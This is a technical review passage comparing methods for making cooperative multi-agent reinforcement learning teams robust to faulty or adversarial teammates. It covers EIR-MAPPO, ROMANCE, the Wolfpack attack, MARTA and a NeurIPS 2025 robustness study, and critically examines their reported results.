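Li and colleagues ran the tests on three tasks. For each of five training runs, they froze the trained policies and belief networks, then trained a new adversary against each agent in turn.

The matrix game has two agents and 100 rounds. In one state the agents score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. If the healthy agent's choices are predictable, an adversary could spoil every round. The healthy agent's best defence is to choose at random, which gives a score of about 50 whatever the adversary does.

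The foraging task has four agents on a 12×12 grid. Li and colleagues turned off collisions in this task so that the adversary couldn't win just by blocking the way. In the StarCraft task, four Marines fight three, so if one of the four is hostile, the battle is three against three.

EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three tasks: 50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. When no agent was faulty, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Although it has to infer which agent is faulty, it also matched an idealized version that is told. Either its belief network identified the faulty agent quickly, or knowing the agent's identity helped little in these tasks.

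The ablation EAR-MAPPO, which has no belief about who has failed and hedges over the prior instead, did worse under attack than EIR-MAPPO. In one StarCraft battle the adversary stepped forward, and two of EAR-MAPPO's half-healthy Marines retreated as though it were coming to help them. This exposed a badly damaged Marine, which the enemy killed at once. EAR-MAPPO's Marines also spread their fire over two enemies, whereas EIR-MAPPO's concentrated theirs, and a healthy Marine moved up to shield two weak ones as they withdrew.

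Li and colleagues also tested milder and less familiar disturbances, including an ally that acts at random, noise in one agent's observations, and adversaries trained against a different algorithm. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO's reward was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. Excluding the version that was given the types, it had the highest reward in nearly every foraging and StarCraft test. The averages combine random allies with deliberate attacks, so they don't show the gain for an ordinary malfunction.

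The explicit belief may explain only part of EIR-MAPPO's results. According to the published settings, the belief network has memory and the policy network does not, so removing the belief network to make EAR-MAPPO seems to have removed the agents' memory as well. A policy with ordinary memory, trained on the same mix of episodes, might learn to treat a teammate that behaves suspiciously differently without calculating a probability. A version of EAR-MAPPO with memory would have tested this.

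### Blaming the wrong teammate

Li and colleagues' agents have the advantage of training on one kind of fault and being told which agent has it. Without that help, identifying the faulty agent is hard, even with far more data than a drone has in flight. Shefin and colleagues found that a healthy agent can trigger the first alarm, so they work backwards from it. They use the critic to find which teammate's actions were affecting that agent most strongly and in a way that amplified small deviations. They then repeat the step from that teammate until they find no stronger source.

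The full method identified the faulty agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of episodes, depending on the task and the learning algorithm. It needs a critic that receives every agent's actions and recordings of normal behaviour for comparison, and it assumes that each episode has only one original fault. It suits an investigation after the mission. If a team in the air used it to decide which member to cut off, 88% accuracy would mean removing a healthy member and keeping the faulty one in about one failure out of eight.

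### A cable-suspended load

The remaining option is to make each agent's policy depend so little on its teammates that the agent doesn't need to know who has failed. Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with three small drones that carry a 1.4 kg basket on one-metre cables. The drones control the basket's position and orientation by changing their own positions.

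Each drone observes its own motion, its identity number, and the load's position, orientation and target. It observes nothing about the other two drones and exchanges no messages with them. The drones all run the same policy, trained with MAPPO in simulation. The policy outputs a desired acceleration and rate of rotation 100 times a second. A conventional controller tracks these values and compensates for the pull of the cable, which it estimates from the drone's accelerometer and rotor speeds.

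In a real indoor flight, the researchers switched off one drone in mid-air. It fell and hung beneath the load, where it swung and added weight. Two cables can't control the load's rotation about the line between their attachment points, but the two remaining drones controlled the rest of its motion. They turned the load by 180 degrees, lowered it by half a metre and moved it one metre sideways. This was a demonstration, and the researchers gave no success rate over repeated flights.

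In another real flight, the researchers took over one drone and made it pull the load outwards by 0.7 m and then push inwards by 0.3 m. The other two drones, still running the learned policy, counteracted these movements.

Zeng and colleagues compared this policy with a fully informed one, which observes the states of all the drones. The conference paper discusses the fully informed policy's failure among its real-world experiments, but that comparison took place only in simulation. Zeng (2025), the master's thesis of the same title, states that it ran in the Gazebo simulator for safety reasons. Nobody flew the fully informed policy with a failed drone. The simulated results, as typical (root-mean-square) errors in the load's position and orientation, were:

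| Simulated test | Policy that ignores teammates | Fully informed policy |
|---|---|---|
| One drone taken over | 0.28 m, 8.9° | 0.42 m, 30.1° |
| One drone switched off | 0.67 m, 50.3° | 1.50 m, 73.4° |

After the failure, the fully informed team oscillated so strongly that the dead drone hanging under the load repeatedly hit the ground. Neither version of the study reports that the team dropped the load.

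The average orientation error of 50 degrees is large partly because it includes the time the load takes to reach each new target and the rotation that two drones can't control. In a separate simulated test with three working drones, the position error was 0.64 m and the orientation error was 33.9 degrees. The commands may have differed between the tests, but the comparison suggests that losing a drone reduced position accuracy only slightly and orientation accuracy more.

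### Why ignoring teammates worked here

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the policies' inputs. The fully informed policy receives the position and motion of a drone dangling under the load, a combination absent from its training, and its response disturbs the load further. The other policy's inputs show the failure only as a load that has moved away from its target, which the policy has learned to correct.

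This account is plausible, but neither policy had trained with failed drones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the missing training. The fully informed policy might have coped if it had trained with failures, or if it had received a status flag indicating that the dead drone's numbers should be ignored. The pursuit agents of Shi and colleagues, which trained on failures and received a marker for a failed teammate, did well.

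Ignoring teammates barely hurt the drones' performance in this task. The two policies learned about equally well when all three drones worked. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the load's position and orientation already contain enough information to estimate what the other drones are doing. The load responds to the combined pull of all the drones, so a drone that corrects the load also compensates for its teammates, whether they are weak, absent or hostile.

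The drones still all depend on one motion-capture system in the laboratory, which measures the load and sends the result to each of them. If that measurement were wrong, all three drones would make matching mistakes. Outdoors, each drone would have to estimate the load's position with its own camera, which would add noise and delay.

Few other tasks offer such a convenient summary. If search drones ignored one another, two might search the same room while none noticed that a third had left its room unsearched. To redivide the work after a loss, the survivors need to know where the others are or what they have finished.

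The information that helps survivors take over a lost teammate's work can also spread a fault, as it did when the hostile Marine stepped forward and its teammates retreated. Limiting what agents observe about one another would prevent this, but the survivors would then be slower to take over. A belief network keeps the information and lets the policy give it less weight when a teammate looks suspect, but it adds delay and sometimes wrongly flags a working teammate.

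For some tasks, a simpler compromise may be to share the team's progress without reporting each agent's condition. In the data-collection missions, a list of sensors whose data hasn't been collected lets the survivors take over a lost drone's work without knowing what happened to it. This would still fail if a faulty drone could mark a sensor as finished without collecting its data.

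## Training against injected faults and adversarial teammates

A team can also prepare for bad teammates by practising with them. During training, a program replaces some of the agents with faulty or hostile ones, and the others learn to earn as much reward as they can in that company. The crash-rate schedules of Zhao and colleagues do this with random faults. Most other methods of this kind add a second learner, an attacker, which searches for the faults that hurt the team most. The ideal result is a team policy $\pi$ that solves

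$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma \in \Sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \hat{\mathbf{a}}_t)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the attacker's policy, $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_t$ is the joint action after the attacker has overwritten part of it, and $\Sigma$ is the set of attackers allowed. An attacker that controlled every agent at every step would leave the team nothing to learn, so each method restricts $\Sigma$ in some way. It can limit how many agents the attacker controls, cap the number of strikes or charge the attacker for each one. In practice the team and the attacker both learn by trial and error, often in turns, and neither ever finds its exact best policy.

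### How many agents to replace

In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) directly control how many agents act against the team during training. Their antagonist-ratio training scheme (ARTS) gives every agent a protagonist policy, which pursues the team's goal, and an antagonist policy, which receives the negative of the team's reward. Before each episode, the program randomly selects a fixed share $R_{\text{ant}}$ of the agents to use their antagonist policies.

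In a team of eight with half the agents hostile, each protagonist could face any of 35 groups of antagonists. Training a separate set of opponents for every group would take too long. ARTS needs only 16 policies, because each one learns from random mixtures of the others. Only the antagonists can tell which side each agent is on.

The test task is a simulated factory with a 5×5 grid of machines. Each agent must visit the right machines for its own four tasks and then leave through an exit within 50 steps. Agents travel on narrow conveyor belts where they can block one another. Phan and colleagues trained teams of four and eight agents with antagonist ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, repeated each training run 50 times, and measured the share of protagonists that finished.

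Protagonists trained without antagonists never reached a completion rate above 50% when at least three quarters of the agents in a test were antagonists. In the eight-agent factory, independent learners trained at an antagonist ratio of 0.75 finished more than 60% of the time when half or more of the agents were antagonists. Part of this gain came from learning the task at all, since independent learners trained without antagonists completed nothing in that factory, even when no antagonists were present.

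The training also made agents cautious. Antagonists approached other agents to block their paths, so the protagonists learned to keep away from all other agents. In the eight-agent factory, protagonists trained at a ratio of 0.75 finished less often with cooperative agents than with hostile ones. Phan and colleagues suggest that they behave "somewhat conservatively" because they can't distinguish friends from antagonists. Avoidance is tolerable in this factory because each agent has its own tasks, but it would stop the work in a task where several agents must cut down the same tree.

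A fixed ratio is also a problem because nobody knows in advance how many agents will fail. RADAR, the method in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021), therefore draws a new ratio between 0 and 1 for every phase of ten episodes. It updates the protagonists after one phase and the antagonists after the next.

The numbers of protagonists and antagonists vary between episodes, but a mixing network like QMIX's is built for a fixed number of agents. RADAR therefore uses VDN's plain sum, which works for any number, and keeps separate sums for protagonists and antagonists. It also scales the return by the share of protagonists in the episode, so that episodes with few antagonists and high scores don't dominate the learning.

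Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in two factories and two predator-prey games, with 20 training runs per method. The other agents in the tests came from separate training runs, so the protagonists had never trained with them. RADAR had the best worst-case score in both factories and in the larger predator-prey game. In the smaller game, ordinary methods did about as well. When half the team was made up of unfamiliar but cooperative agents, RADAR was slightly behind the ordinary methods in three of the four settings and ahead in the 16-agent factory.

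Some of that small drop in performance may come from a rounding rule. The published algorithm rounds the number of antagonists up, so if implemented as written, it puts at least one in every training episode. With four agents, there would be one, two, three or four antagonists equally often. The protagonists would never train as a full healthy team, and a quarter of the phases would contain no protagonists.

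The experiments also show why a single ratio is hard to choose. In the four-agent factory, RADAR with a fixed ratio of 0 did better on average than with 0.5, but in the 16-agent factory, which had the same kind of tasks, 0.5 was clearly better. Versions with only one protagonist learned fastest at first, then got worse as the antagonists learned to stall the protagonist. M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG in which each agent treats all the others as opponents, did worst in every setting.

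In the factories, the ordinary methods' worst-case scores were especially poor with 16 agents, even though a larger team has more agents to spare. RADAR's worst-case scores were better with 16 agents than with four. In the small factory, a single antagonist parked on the entry path keeps the agents behind it from entering, and no training can change that.

### ROMANCE and its population of attackers

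A team that trains against one attacker may learn to handle only that attacker's behavior. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address this in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* with ROMANCE, which trains the team against a changing population of attackers.

Each attacker can change at most $K$ actions per episode. At every step it either waits or picks a victim, which is then forced to take the action with the lowest value under its own Q-function. The attacker therefore learns only which agent to attack and when. Forcing the lowest-value action worked poorly for sustained sabotage in Lin and colleagues' Stalker test, but it suits single-step attacks because the victim returns to its normal policy at the next step.

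An attacker with a limited budget tends to spend it at once. ROMANCE discourages this by penalizing attackers that depart from a reference policy which rarely strikes. It also rewards the population for variety. If $L_{\text{opt}}$ is an attacker's ordinary learning loss, including the penalty, and $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how differently the attackers choose their victims in the same situations, then the population of $n_p$ attackers minimizes

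$$\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{j=1}^{n_p} L_{\text{opt}}(\phi_j) - \alpha L_{\text{div}}$$

Here $\phi_j$ stands for the network weights of attacker $j$, and $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. The training loop keeps an archive of earlier attackers and repeats these steps:

1. Select $n_p$ attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage to the current team.
2. Let them play against the team, whose policy stays fixed, and update them with the loss above. The updated attackers count as new ones.
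3. Compare each new attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the two differ enough, add the new one. If not, keep one of the two at random.
4. If the archive is over its size limit, delete the oldest attacker.
5. Fix the attackers and train the team against them with QMIX.

The archive matters because a population that only moved forward would lose its early tricks, and the team could forget how to handle them.

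Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE on six SMAC maps with five training runs each. RARL, an older method, trains against one attacker that keeps adapting to the team, and RAP extends it to several attackers without ROMANCE's selection for variety. These are the win rates in percent, averaged over the six maps:

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95.3 | 74.6 | 32.4 |
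| Random attacks | 96.4 | 76.3 | 53.5 |
| RARL | 87.4 | 69.4 | 57.7 |
| RAP | 93.7 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| ROMANCE | 96.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

The largest gain was on `3m`, where ordinary QMIX won 20.7% of games against evolved attackers and ROMANCE won 89.7%. ROMANCE also won more often than QMIX when the attackers could strike more often than in training. On `2s3z`, with 14 strikes per episode instead of eight, ROMANCE won 41.5% of games and QMIX won 2.8%.

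On one map, an attack drew the team's Marauder, a sturdy infantry unit, away from the group at the start of the battle. The QMIX team attacked anyway and suffered heavy damage, while the ROMANCE team fell back and waited for the Marauder to return. Waiting makes sense when a fault is brief, but if the unit is permanently broken, the team could keep waiting until it loses.

The last column favours ROMANCE because its own method generated the test attackers, though in separate runs. Against random attacks, which are closer to ordinary malfunctions, ROMANCE scored about 9 points higher than QMIX and 3 higher than RAP. Variety did help within ROMANCE. On one map, performance suffered when $\alpha$ was zero or close to it, but raising it further made little difference.

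Variety may matter less in other tasks. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies teams in which some members stop cooperating and take more than their share. Training against one free-rider that adapts clearly helped, but training against four, or a "league" of them, added no clear benefit. In all three cases, the best free-rider scored roughly 1.2 to 1.5, where values near 1 mean it gains almost nothing. When the team trained against a free-rider that doesn't learn, the best free-rider scored 1.8 to 2.2.

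### The Wolfpack attack

ROMANCE's attackers strike one agent at a time, which leaves the others free to help. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also targets the helpers. It first hits one randomly chosen agent for a single step. Over the next few steps, it hits the teammates most likely to respond, for example by healing the victim or moving to guard it.

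The attack predicts which teammates will respond by calculating how much the first strike lowers the team's Q-value, then how a learning update based on that drop would change each teammate's own Q-values. It next targets the teammates whose Q-values would change most. A separate network predicts the next 20 steps of the game, and the attack is more likely to begin when it would harm the team most.

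WALL, the matching defence, simply trains the team under this attack. Over six SMAC maps and five training runs, the average win rates in percent were:

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
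| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Training against ROMANCE's varied attackers gave no advantage here over training against random attacks. The two methods differed by 4 points under Wolfpack, a small gap compared with the variation between training runs, which reached 30 points on some maps. A population of attackers can vary in whom and when it strikes without including anything like a coordinated attack. WALL did well in all four conditions, including the two kinds of attack it had not trained on.

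The two tables also differ on how dangerous evolved attackers are. On `3m`, where both studies seem to allow four strikes per episode, ordinary QMIX won 20.7% of games in the ROMANCE study and 66.5% in the Wolfpack study. Retraining the attackers and the team can evidently change the win rate by more than many of the gains these papers report. Comparisons within one table are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between tables.

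Lee and colleagues varied the parts of their attack on two maps, and the hardest attack was not always the best one to train against. Choosing the starting moment with the prediction network produced more robust teams than choosing it at random, but concentrating too heavily on the most damaging moments made teams less robust because they practised in too few situations. Hitting a random agent first worked better in training than always hitting the most important one, probably for the same reason. With eight Marines, three follow-up victims gave the best defence, and four disrupted learning.

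### MARTA's Switcher and Adversary

MARTA, the most recent of these methods, comes from Mguni and colleagues and centers on choosing when faults happen. During training, it adds two learners to a team of $N$ agents. The Switcher decides when a fault happens and which agent has it, and the Adversary decides what that agent does. They are separate because real faults are rare and matter much more in some situations than in others. In slides for ICML 2026, Mguni and colleagues argue that a team under constant attack becomes too cautious and wastes training on faults that hardly matter.

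At each step, the agents propose their usual actions and the Adversary proposes a faulty action for every agent. The Switcher then picks a number $g_t$ from 0 to $N$. If it picks 0, all the agents carry out their own actions. If it picks $i$, only agent $i$ switches to the Adversary's action. The Adversary can act at random or learn to do the most harm. In the published pseudocode, a fault has some chance of continuing at the next step, but with the settings tried, faults last only one to two steps on average unless the Switcher picks the same agent again.

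The Switcher tries to maximize

$$v_S = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + c\,\mathbf{1}[g_t \neq 0]\big)\right]$$

It gains whatever the team loses, and pays a cost $c$ for each step with a fault. The effect of the cost is clearest at a single moment. Let $V_0$ be the return the team can expect if nothing fails now, and $V_i$ the return if agent $i$ fails and the others respond as well as they can. The Switcher compares $V_0$ with $c + \min_i V_i$ and takes the smaller, so it causes a fault exactly when

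$$V_0 - \min_i V_i > c$$

Suppose a fault on an empty stretch of road would lower a team of vehicles' score by 0.5 points, and a fault at a crossing would lower it by 6. With $c = 0$, the Switcher triggers faults in both places. With $c = 2$, it triggers them only at the crossing, and with $c = 10$ it never triggers any, which is the same as ordinary training. In Traffic Junction, the trained Switcher concentrated faults at crossings and at the points where agents enter and leave the grid. Raising $c$ made it trigger faults less often.

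The right value of $c$ depends on the scale of the rewards. A value of 2 would be tiny in the pursuit task, where returns reach several hundred, and prohibitive in foraging, where the teams' returns stay below 1. A variant, MARTA-B, replaces $c$ with a fixed limit on the number of faults and adds the number remaining to the state, so the Switcher can learn to save faults for later. ROMANCE's limit of $K$ strikes works the same way. Such a limit is easier to set than $c$ if an engineer has some idea of how often faults happen.

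After training, the agents act without the Switcher or the Adversary, so MARTA adds nothing to their running time. It also gives them no signal about which teammate has failed, so they have to rely on the policies they learned.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a single minimax value, which is the same whichever side commits to its policy first. They also prove that a version of Q-learning finds the solution in the tabular case, where the program stores a separate value for every combination of state, actions and Switcher choice. They do this by showing that each round of updates shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a constant factor. The budgeted variant has a similar guarantee.

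A second result covers linear approximation, where the program estimates values as weighted sums of fixed features. Learning still converges, but the error of the final estimate can be up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times that of the best weighted sum. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factor listed for the experiments, this factor is about seven.

The experiments use deep networks, and Mguni and colleagues state that the guarantees don't extend to them. The idealized game is also easier for the team than a Dec-POMDP, because its update rule picks the healthy agents' best response to the faulty action as if they had the full state and could see the fault as it happened. Real agents would have to infer the fault from partial observations. The proofs therefore show that the training problem has a stable solution, but not that a trained team will be close to it.

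### MARTA's gains in absolute terms

The researchers attached MARTA to QMIX and VDN and tested with faults present. The table gives the average return at the end of training, over three training runs per method:

| Task | QMIX | With MARTA | Gain | VDN | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% | −40.1 | −24.9 | 37.8% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3.2% |
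| SimpleTag | 395.3 | 479.8 | 21.4% | 346.8 | 420.3 | 21.2% |
| SMACv2 `3m` | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% | 2.57 | 5.57 | 116.7% |
| SMACv2 `8m` | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% | 5.08 | 5.58 | 9.8% |
| SMACv2 `2s3z` | 4.87 | 6.08 | 24.8% | 6.05 | 7.31 | 20.8% |

MARTA improved the average in all 12 comparisons, which would be unlikely if it had no effect, but the percentage gains are a poor measure of the effect's size. With QMIX, the 114.9% gain on the three-Marine map is a rise of 1.31 points, and the 24.8% gain on `2s3z` is a rise of 1.21. The first percentage is much larger mainly because QMIX scored near zero on that map without MARTA.

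The absolute scores are also low. The maximum StarCraft return, for a complete victory, is usually about 20. If Mguni and colleagues kept that scale, a team with a return of 2.45 does some damage but nearly always loses. MARTA would then have improved a losing team, but the result would not show whether it can turn defeats into wins.

On the eight-Marine map, the QMIX gain was 0.39 points, about the size of the variation between training runs, so it could be chance. Part of the difference between the two maps comes from the fault model. In both QMIX tests, one randomly drawn agent malfunctions with probability 0.2 at each step, which corrupts 6.7% of all actions in a team of three and 2.5% in a team of eight. The larger team therefore had less to recover from, and it also had more healthy members to compensate.

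Three runs are few for results this variable. VDN's 116.7% gain is the largest in the table, but the difference in scores is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The three ordinary VDN runs had a mean score of 2.57 and a standard deviation of 3.14. The SimpleTag gains are much steadier and are probably the best evidence that MARTA works.

The foraging result has another possible explanation. Ordinary VDN scored 0.94 without any fault training, the same as QMIX with MARTA, even though the VDN teams faced twice the per-step failure probability. The ordinary QMIX runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Some of them seem to have learned the task badly, and MARTA seems to have helped prevent this. If so, much of the 44.6% improvement came from better training in general, and an engineer could have obtained it by switching to VDN.

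MARTA can also slow learning. In Traffic Junction, the QMIX team with MARTA ended with the higher return, but its score summed over all of training was 42% worse because it improved slowly at first.

Mguni and colleagues tested whether the timing of faults matters by replacing the learned Switcher with a random trigger. The learned Switcher produced much better results in the particle-world pursuit task. This supports the idea that timing matters, provided both versions caused about the same number of faults. If the random trigger caused more, the comparison would partly measure the number of faults instead of their timing.

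### Fixed and shifting faults

The most informative comparison is with the method Li and colleagues built for Byzantine teammates, which Mguni and colleagues call EIR. In EIR, each agent keeps updating its belief about which teammate is faulty. In the first of two fault conditions, one fixed agent malfunctioned with a constant probability in both training and testing. In the second, any agent could malfunction at any step of the test, so the fault moved around the team, which training had not prepared the agents for.

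The two methods did about equally well with the fixed fault. With shifting faults, MARTA did better in all four tasks. It had fewer collisions in Traffic Junction, fewer failures in foraging, more captures in pursuit, and more concentrated fire in the three-Marine battle.

This fits each method's assumptions. EIR trains with at most one lasting fault per episode, so evidence about which agent is faulty is useful. When the fault moves to a different agent at the next step, a belief based on the last few steps points to an agent that is working again. MARTA's agents keep no explicit belief and train with faults that move, so a moving fault misleads them less.

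EIR was as good as MARTA for faults that stay with one agent, as a drone's bent propeller would, so the comparison doesn't show that beliefs are a bad idea. Shifting faults are more like interference that garbles a command to one drone and then to another. The StarCraft measure is also indirect, since a team can concentrate its fire and still lose.

### Fault tolerance and normal performance

Whether fault training is worth its cost in normal play depends on how common faults are. If it costs a healthy team $L$ points of win rate and adds $G$ points when there is a fault, it pays off only if the share of missions with a fault is above

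$$\frac{L}{L + G}$$

In the ROMANCE study, RARL's average win rate was 7.9 points lower than ordinary QMIX's without an attack and 25.3 points higher against evolved attackers, so RARL would be worth using only if more than about 24% of missions faced such an attacker. RARL did worse than QMIX against random attacks, so it was never worth using for ordinary malfunctions.

Yuan and colleagues attribute RARL's poor normal play to its focus on the worst case, which makes the team pessimistic. That may be partly true, but a low average can also come from failed training runs rather than caution. In the Wolfpack study, RARL won 84.0% of unattacked games on the map `1c3s5z`, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points over five runs. Four runs at 99% and one at 24% would give almost exactly these figures. The team in the fifth run would have failed to learn the game, perhaps because the attacker was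 too strong too early.

The behaviour of the ARTS agents is better evidence of real over-caution, since they avoided harmless teammates. There were up to three antagonists for each protagonist, and they were active throughout every episode. ROMANCE and WALL limited the number of strikes, and their average win rates without an attack were within 2 points of ordinary QMIX's or above it. But these maps are easy for a healthy team, and QMIX won more than 95% of games on average. Precautions would probably reduce performance more on a harder task, where a team has no strength to spare.

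This trade-off is harder to judge for MARTA because every return in its table comes from tests with faults, which don't show how much the training hurts a healthy team's performance. Lowering $c$ should improve fault tolerance but worsen normal play, and a plot of both against $c$ would let an engineer choose a value. The base algorithm's settings also deserve attention. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that researchers usually tune them for cooperation in ideal simulators, and that the resulting policies often fail under real-world uncertainties.

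### When injected failures may be unnecessary

For agents that simply disappear, training with teams of different sizes may be a simpler alternative to injecting faults. In the data-collection task of de Souza Lamenza and colleagues, training with failures gave no consistent benefit once the policy had practised with such teams. RADAR's random ratio also varies the number of healthy agents from one phase to the next as a side effect, so some of its advantage might come from that variety alone.

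None of the comparisons above includes a team trained only on varied team sizes. Adding one would be simple, and it would separate the skill of coping with missing teammates from that of coping with erratic ones. Such a team would learn to divide the work among fewer members but would get no practice with a teammate that walks the wrong way, blocks a path or draws others out of position. If this team, which is easier to train, matched MARTA when agents vanished but fell behind when they acted erratically, engineers would know which faults justify training an attacker.

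## Whether robustness to one failure carries over to another

Training a team with particular faults prepares it for those faults and sometimes for others. Teams trained on the Wolfpack attack also did well against ROMANCE's attackers, but they lost most games on `2s3z` under the interaction-breaking attack. MARTA and EIR did about equally well when the faults in training and testing matched, but Mguni and colleagues found that MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step.

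The broadest evidence comes from *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which Simin Li, Zihao Mao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They trained ordinary teams without faults, then tested each one under 13 kinds of disturbance to see whether teams that withstood one also withstood the others.

### Two separate scores

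The study defines robustness as the return a policy $\pi$ earns while a disturbance lasts:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[V^\pi_u(s_0)\big]$$

Here $u$ is a randomly drawn disturbance, $s_0$ is an ordinary starting state, and $V^\pi_u(s_0)$ is the expected discounted return when the disturbance acts throughout the episode. Resilience is the return after it has ended:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[V^\pi(s_u)\big]$$

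The episode now starts in $s_u$, a state that the disturbance has put the team in. Nothing disturbs the team after that, so $V^\pi$ is the ordinary expected return.

Suppose five drones are flying in formation and one starts to swerve at random. Robustness is how well the team keeps flying while that drone is swerving. If the drone works normally again after a minute, but the formation has scattered by then, resilience is how well the five regroup.

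A team can be robust to a disturbance but struggle after it ends, or the reverse, as two simulated cases with two quadrotors each show. In one, misleading noise in both drones' observations pushed them slowly off their targets, but once it stopped they flew to their targets without trouble. In the other, the drones still reached a shared target after the researchers added more and larger obstacles. When they restarted close to the target with the extra obstacles gone, one drone accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. (The study's appendix has the headings of these two cases swapped.) The researchers think the policy responded to the new situation as if it were a similar one from training that needed a different response.

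This definition of resilience doesn't fit a destroyed drone, which never starts working again. The survivors have to regroup while the disturbance lasts, so their success counts as robustness. The two scores are also linked. The recovery test starts from the state each team reached under the disturbance, so a team that was barely disturbed has less to recover from.

Other researchers use the words differently. Phan and colleagues called their training "resilient" although they tested it with antagonists still present. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses "cooperative resilience" to cover both absorbing a disruption and recovering from it. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) scores recovery by the extra work it takes, relative to the work that remained when the disruption struck, so a team that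 recovers quickly scores better than one that recovers only through a lot of extra work.

### Thirteen disturbances in four simulators

The study covers 18 tasks in four environments. Six tasks use simulated quadrotors, for example to hold a formation around obstacles or fly through an opposing group without colliding. Six use a pair of robot hands, and the other six involve traffic control and voltage regulation in power grids. The simulators reproduce real robots or use real data.

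The researchers compared MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO in which every agent has its own network. They varied 15 training settings one at a time and trained each version with five random seeds. These are the 13 disturbances:

| What changes | How the change is chosen | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, worst for the moment, or learned to do lasting harm | All agents mildly, or one agent more strongly |
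| Actions | Random, worst for the moment, or learned to do lasting harm | All agents mildly, or one agent more strongly |
| Environment | Worst result from 50 sampled variations | The whole team |

Each team had 27 tests: one undisturbed, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. The total of 82,620 experiments is $5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34$, where 34 is the number of versions. This formula implies 3,060 trained teams, so most of the experiments are repeated tests of the same teams.

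In the quadrotor tasks, the environment variations include obstacle size and the collision penalty. Changing the penalty changes a team's score even if it flies exactly as before, so this result only partly reflects how well teams fly in unfamiliar conditions.

### Faults on one action in five

The action disturbances come closest to a misbehaving teammate, but most are mild. As in the model of partial enemy control, an affected agent follows a disturbed policy with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy otherwise. The value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2 when one agent is affected and 0.1 when all are, far below the value of 1 that represents a dead motor. No agent freezes or disappears in any of the tests, and none acts at random for a whole episode.

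One of the 13 disturbances may be an exception. In the main text, every single-agent action fault has a probability of 0.2, but in the appendix the learned worst-case agent takes its harmful actions with probability 1. If the appendix is right, that agent is a true adversarial teammate. Either way, the study did not test frozen, removed or fully erratic teammates.

The single-agent tests also disturb a smaller share of the team's actions as the team grows. With two agents, a 20% fault in one affects 10% of all actions, as much as a 10% fault in both. In the largest power grid, which has 38 agents, the same 20% fault in one agent affects about 0.5%. The one-agent and all-agent results could therefore differ because of the total amount of disturbance as well as which agents were affected.

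### When good teamwork is enough

Under mild disturbances, the teams that did best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as disturbances did more damage, and its strength correlated with the damage at 0.85 in absolute value for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. The researchers therefore recommend simply training the best team possible when disturbances are small.

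The trend is least certain for action disturbances, where the correlation for robustness was only 0.37 and could be due to chance. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers left out MADDPG, whose teams withstood faults in a single agent unusually well.

Some of the trend may be statistical. If a disturbance is so harsh that every team fails, all the scores cluster near the bottom, and nothing could predict which team does best. Ordinary QMIX teams won no games on `2s3z` with one unit missing, so their normal win rates could not have predicted any differences in how they coped. A weak link between normal and disturbed performance under harsh disturbances means that good teamwork isn't enough, but not that special training would help.

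### Limited transfer between disturbances

The researchers measured transfer by correlating the scores for each pair of disturbances. Scores were less correlated between observation, action and environment disturbances than within each kind, so a team that copes with noisy sensors may do badly when its commands go wrong. They were also less correlated between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents, so a team that tolerates slight errors by every member may fail when one member makes larger errors.

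The study describes these results as "uncorrelated", but its statistical tests show only that some correlations were lower than others. The tests also seem to overstate the evidence, apparently because they count pairs of disturbances twice. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported statistics imply samples of 156 and 144. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between observation, action and environment disturbances would remain significant, but the difference between disturbances to one agent and to all agents probably would not.

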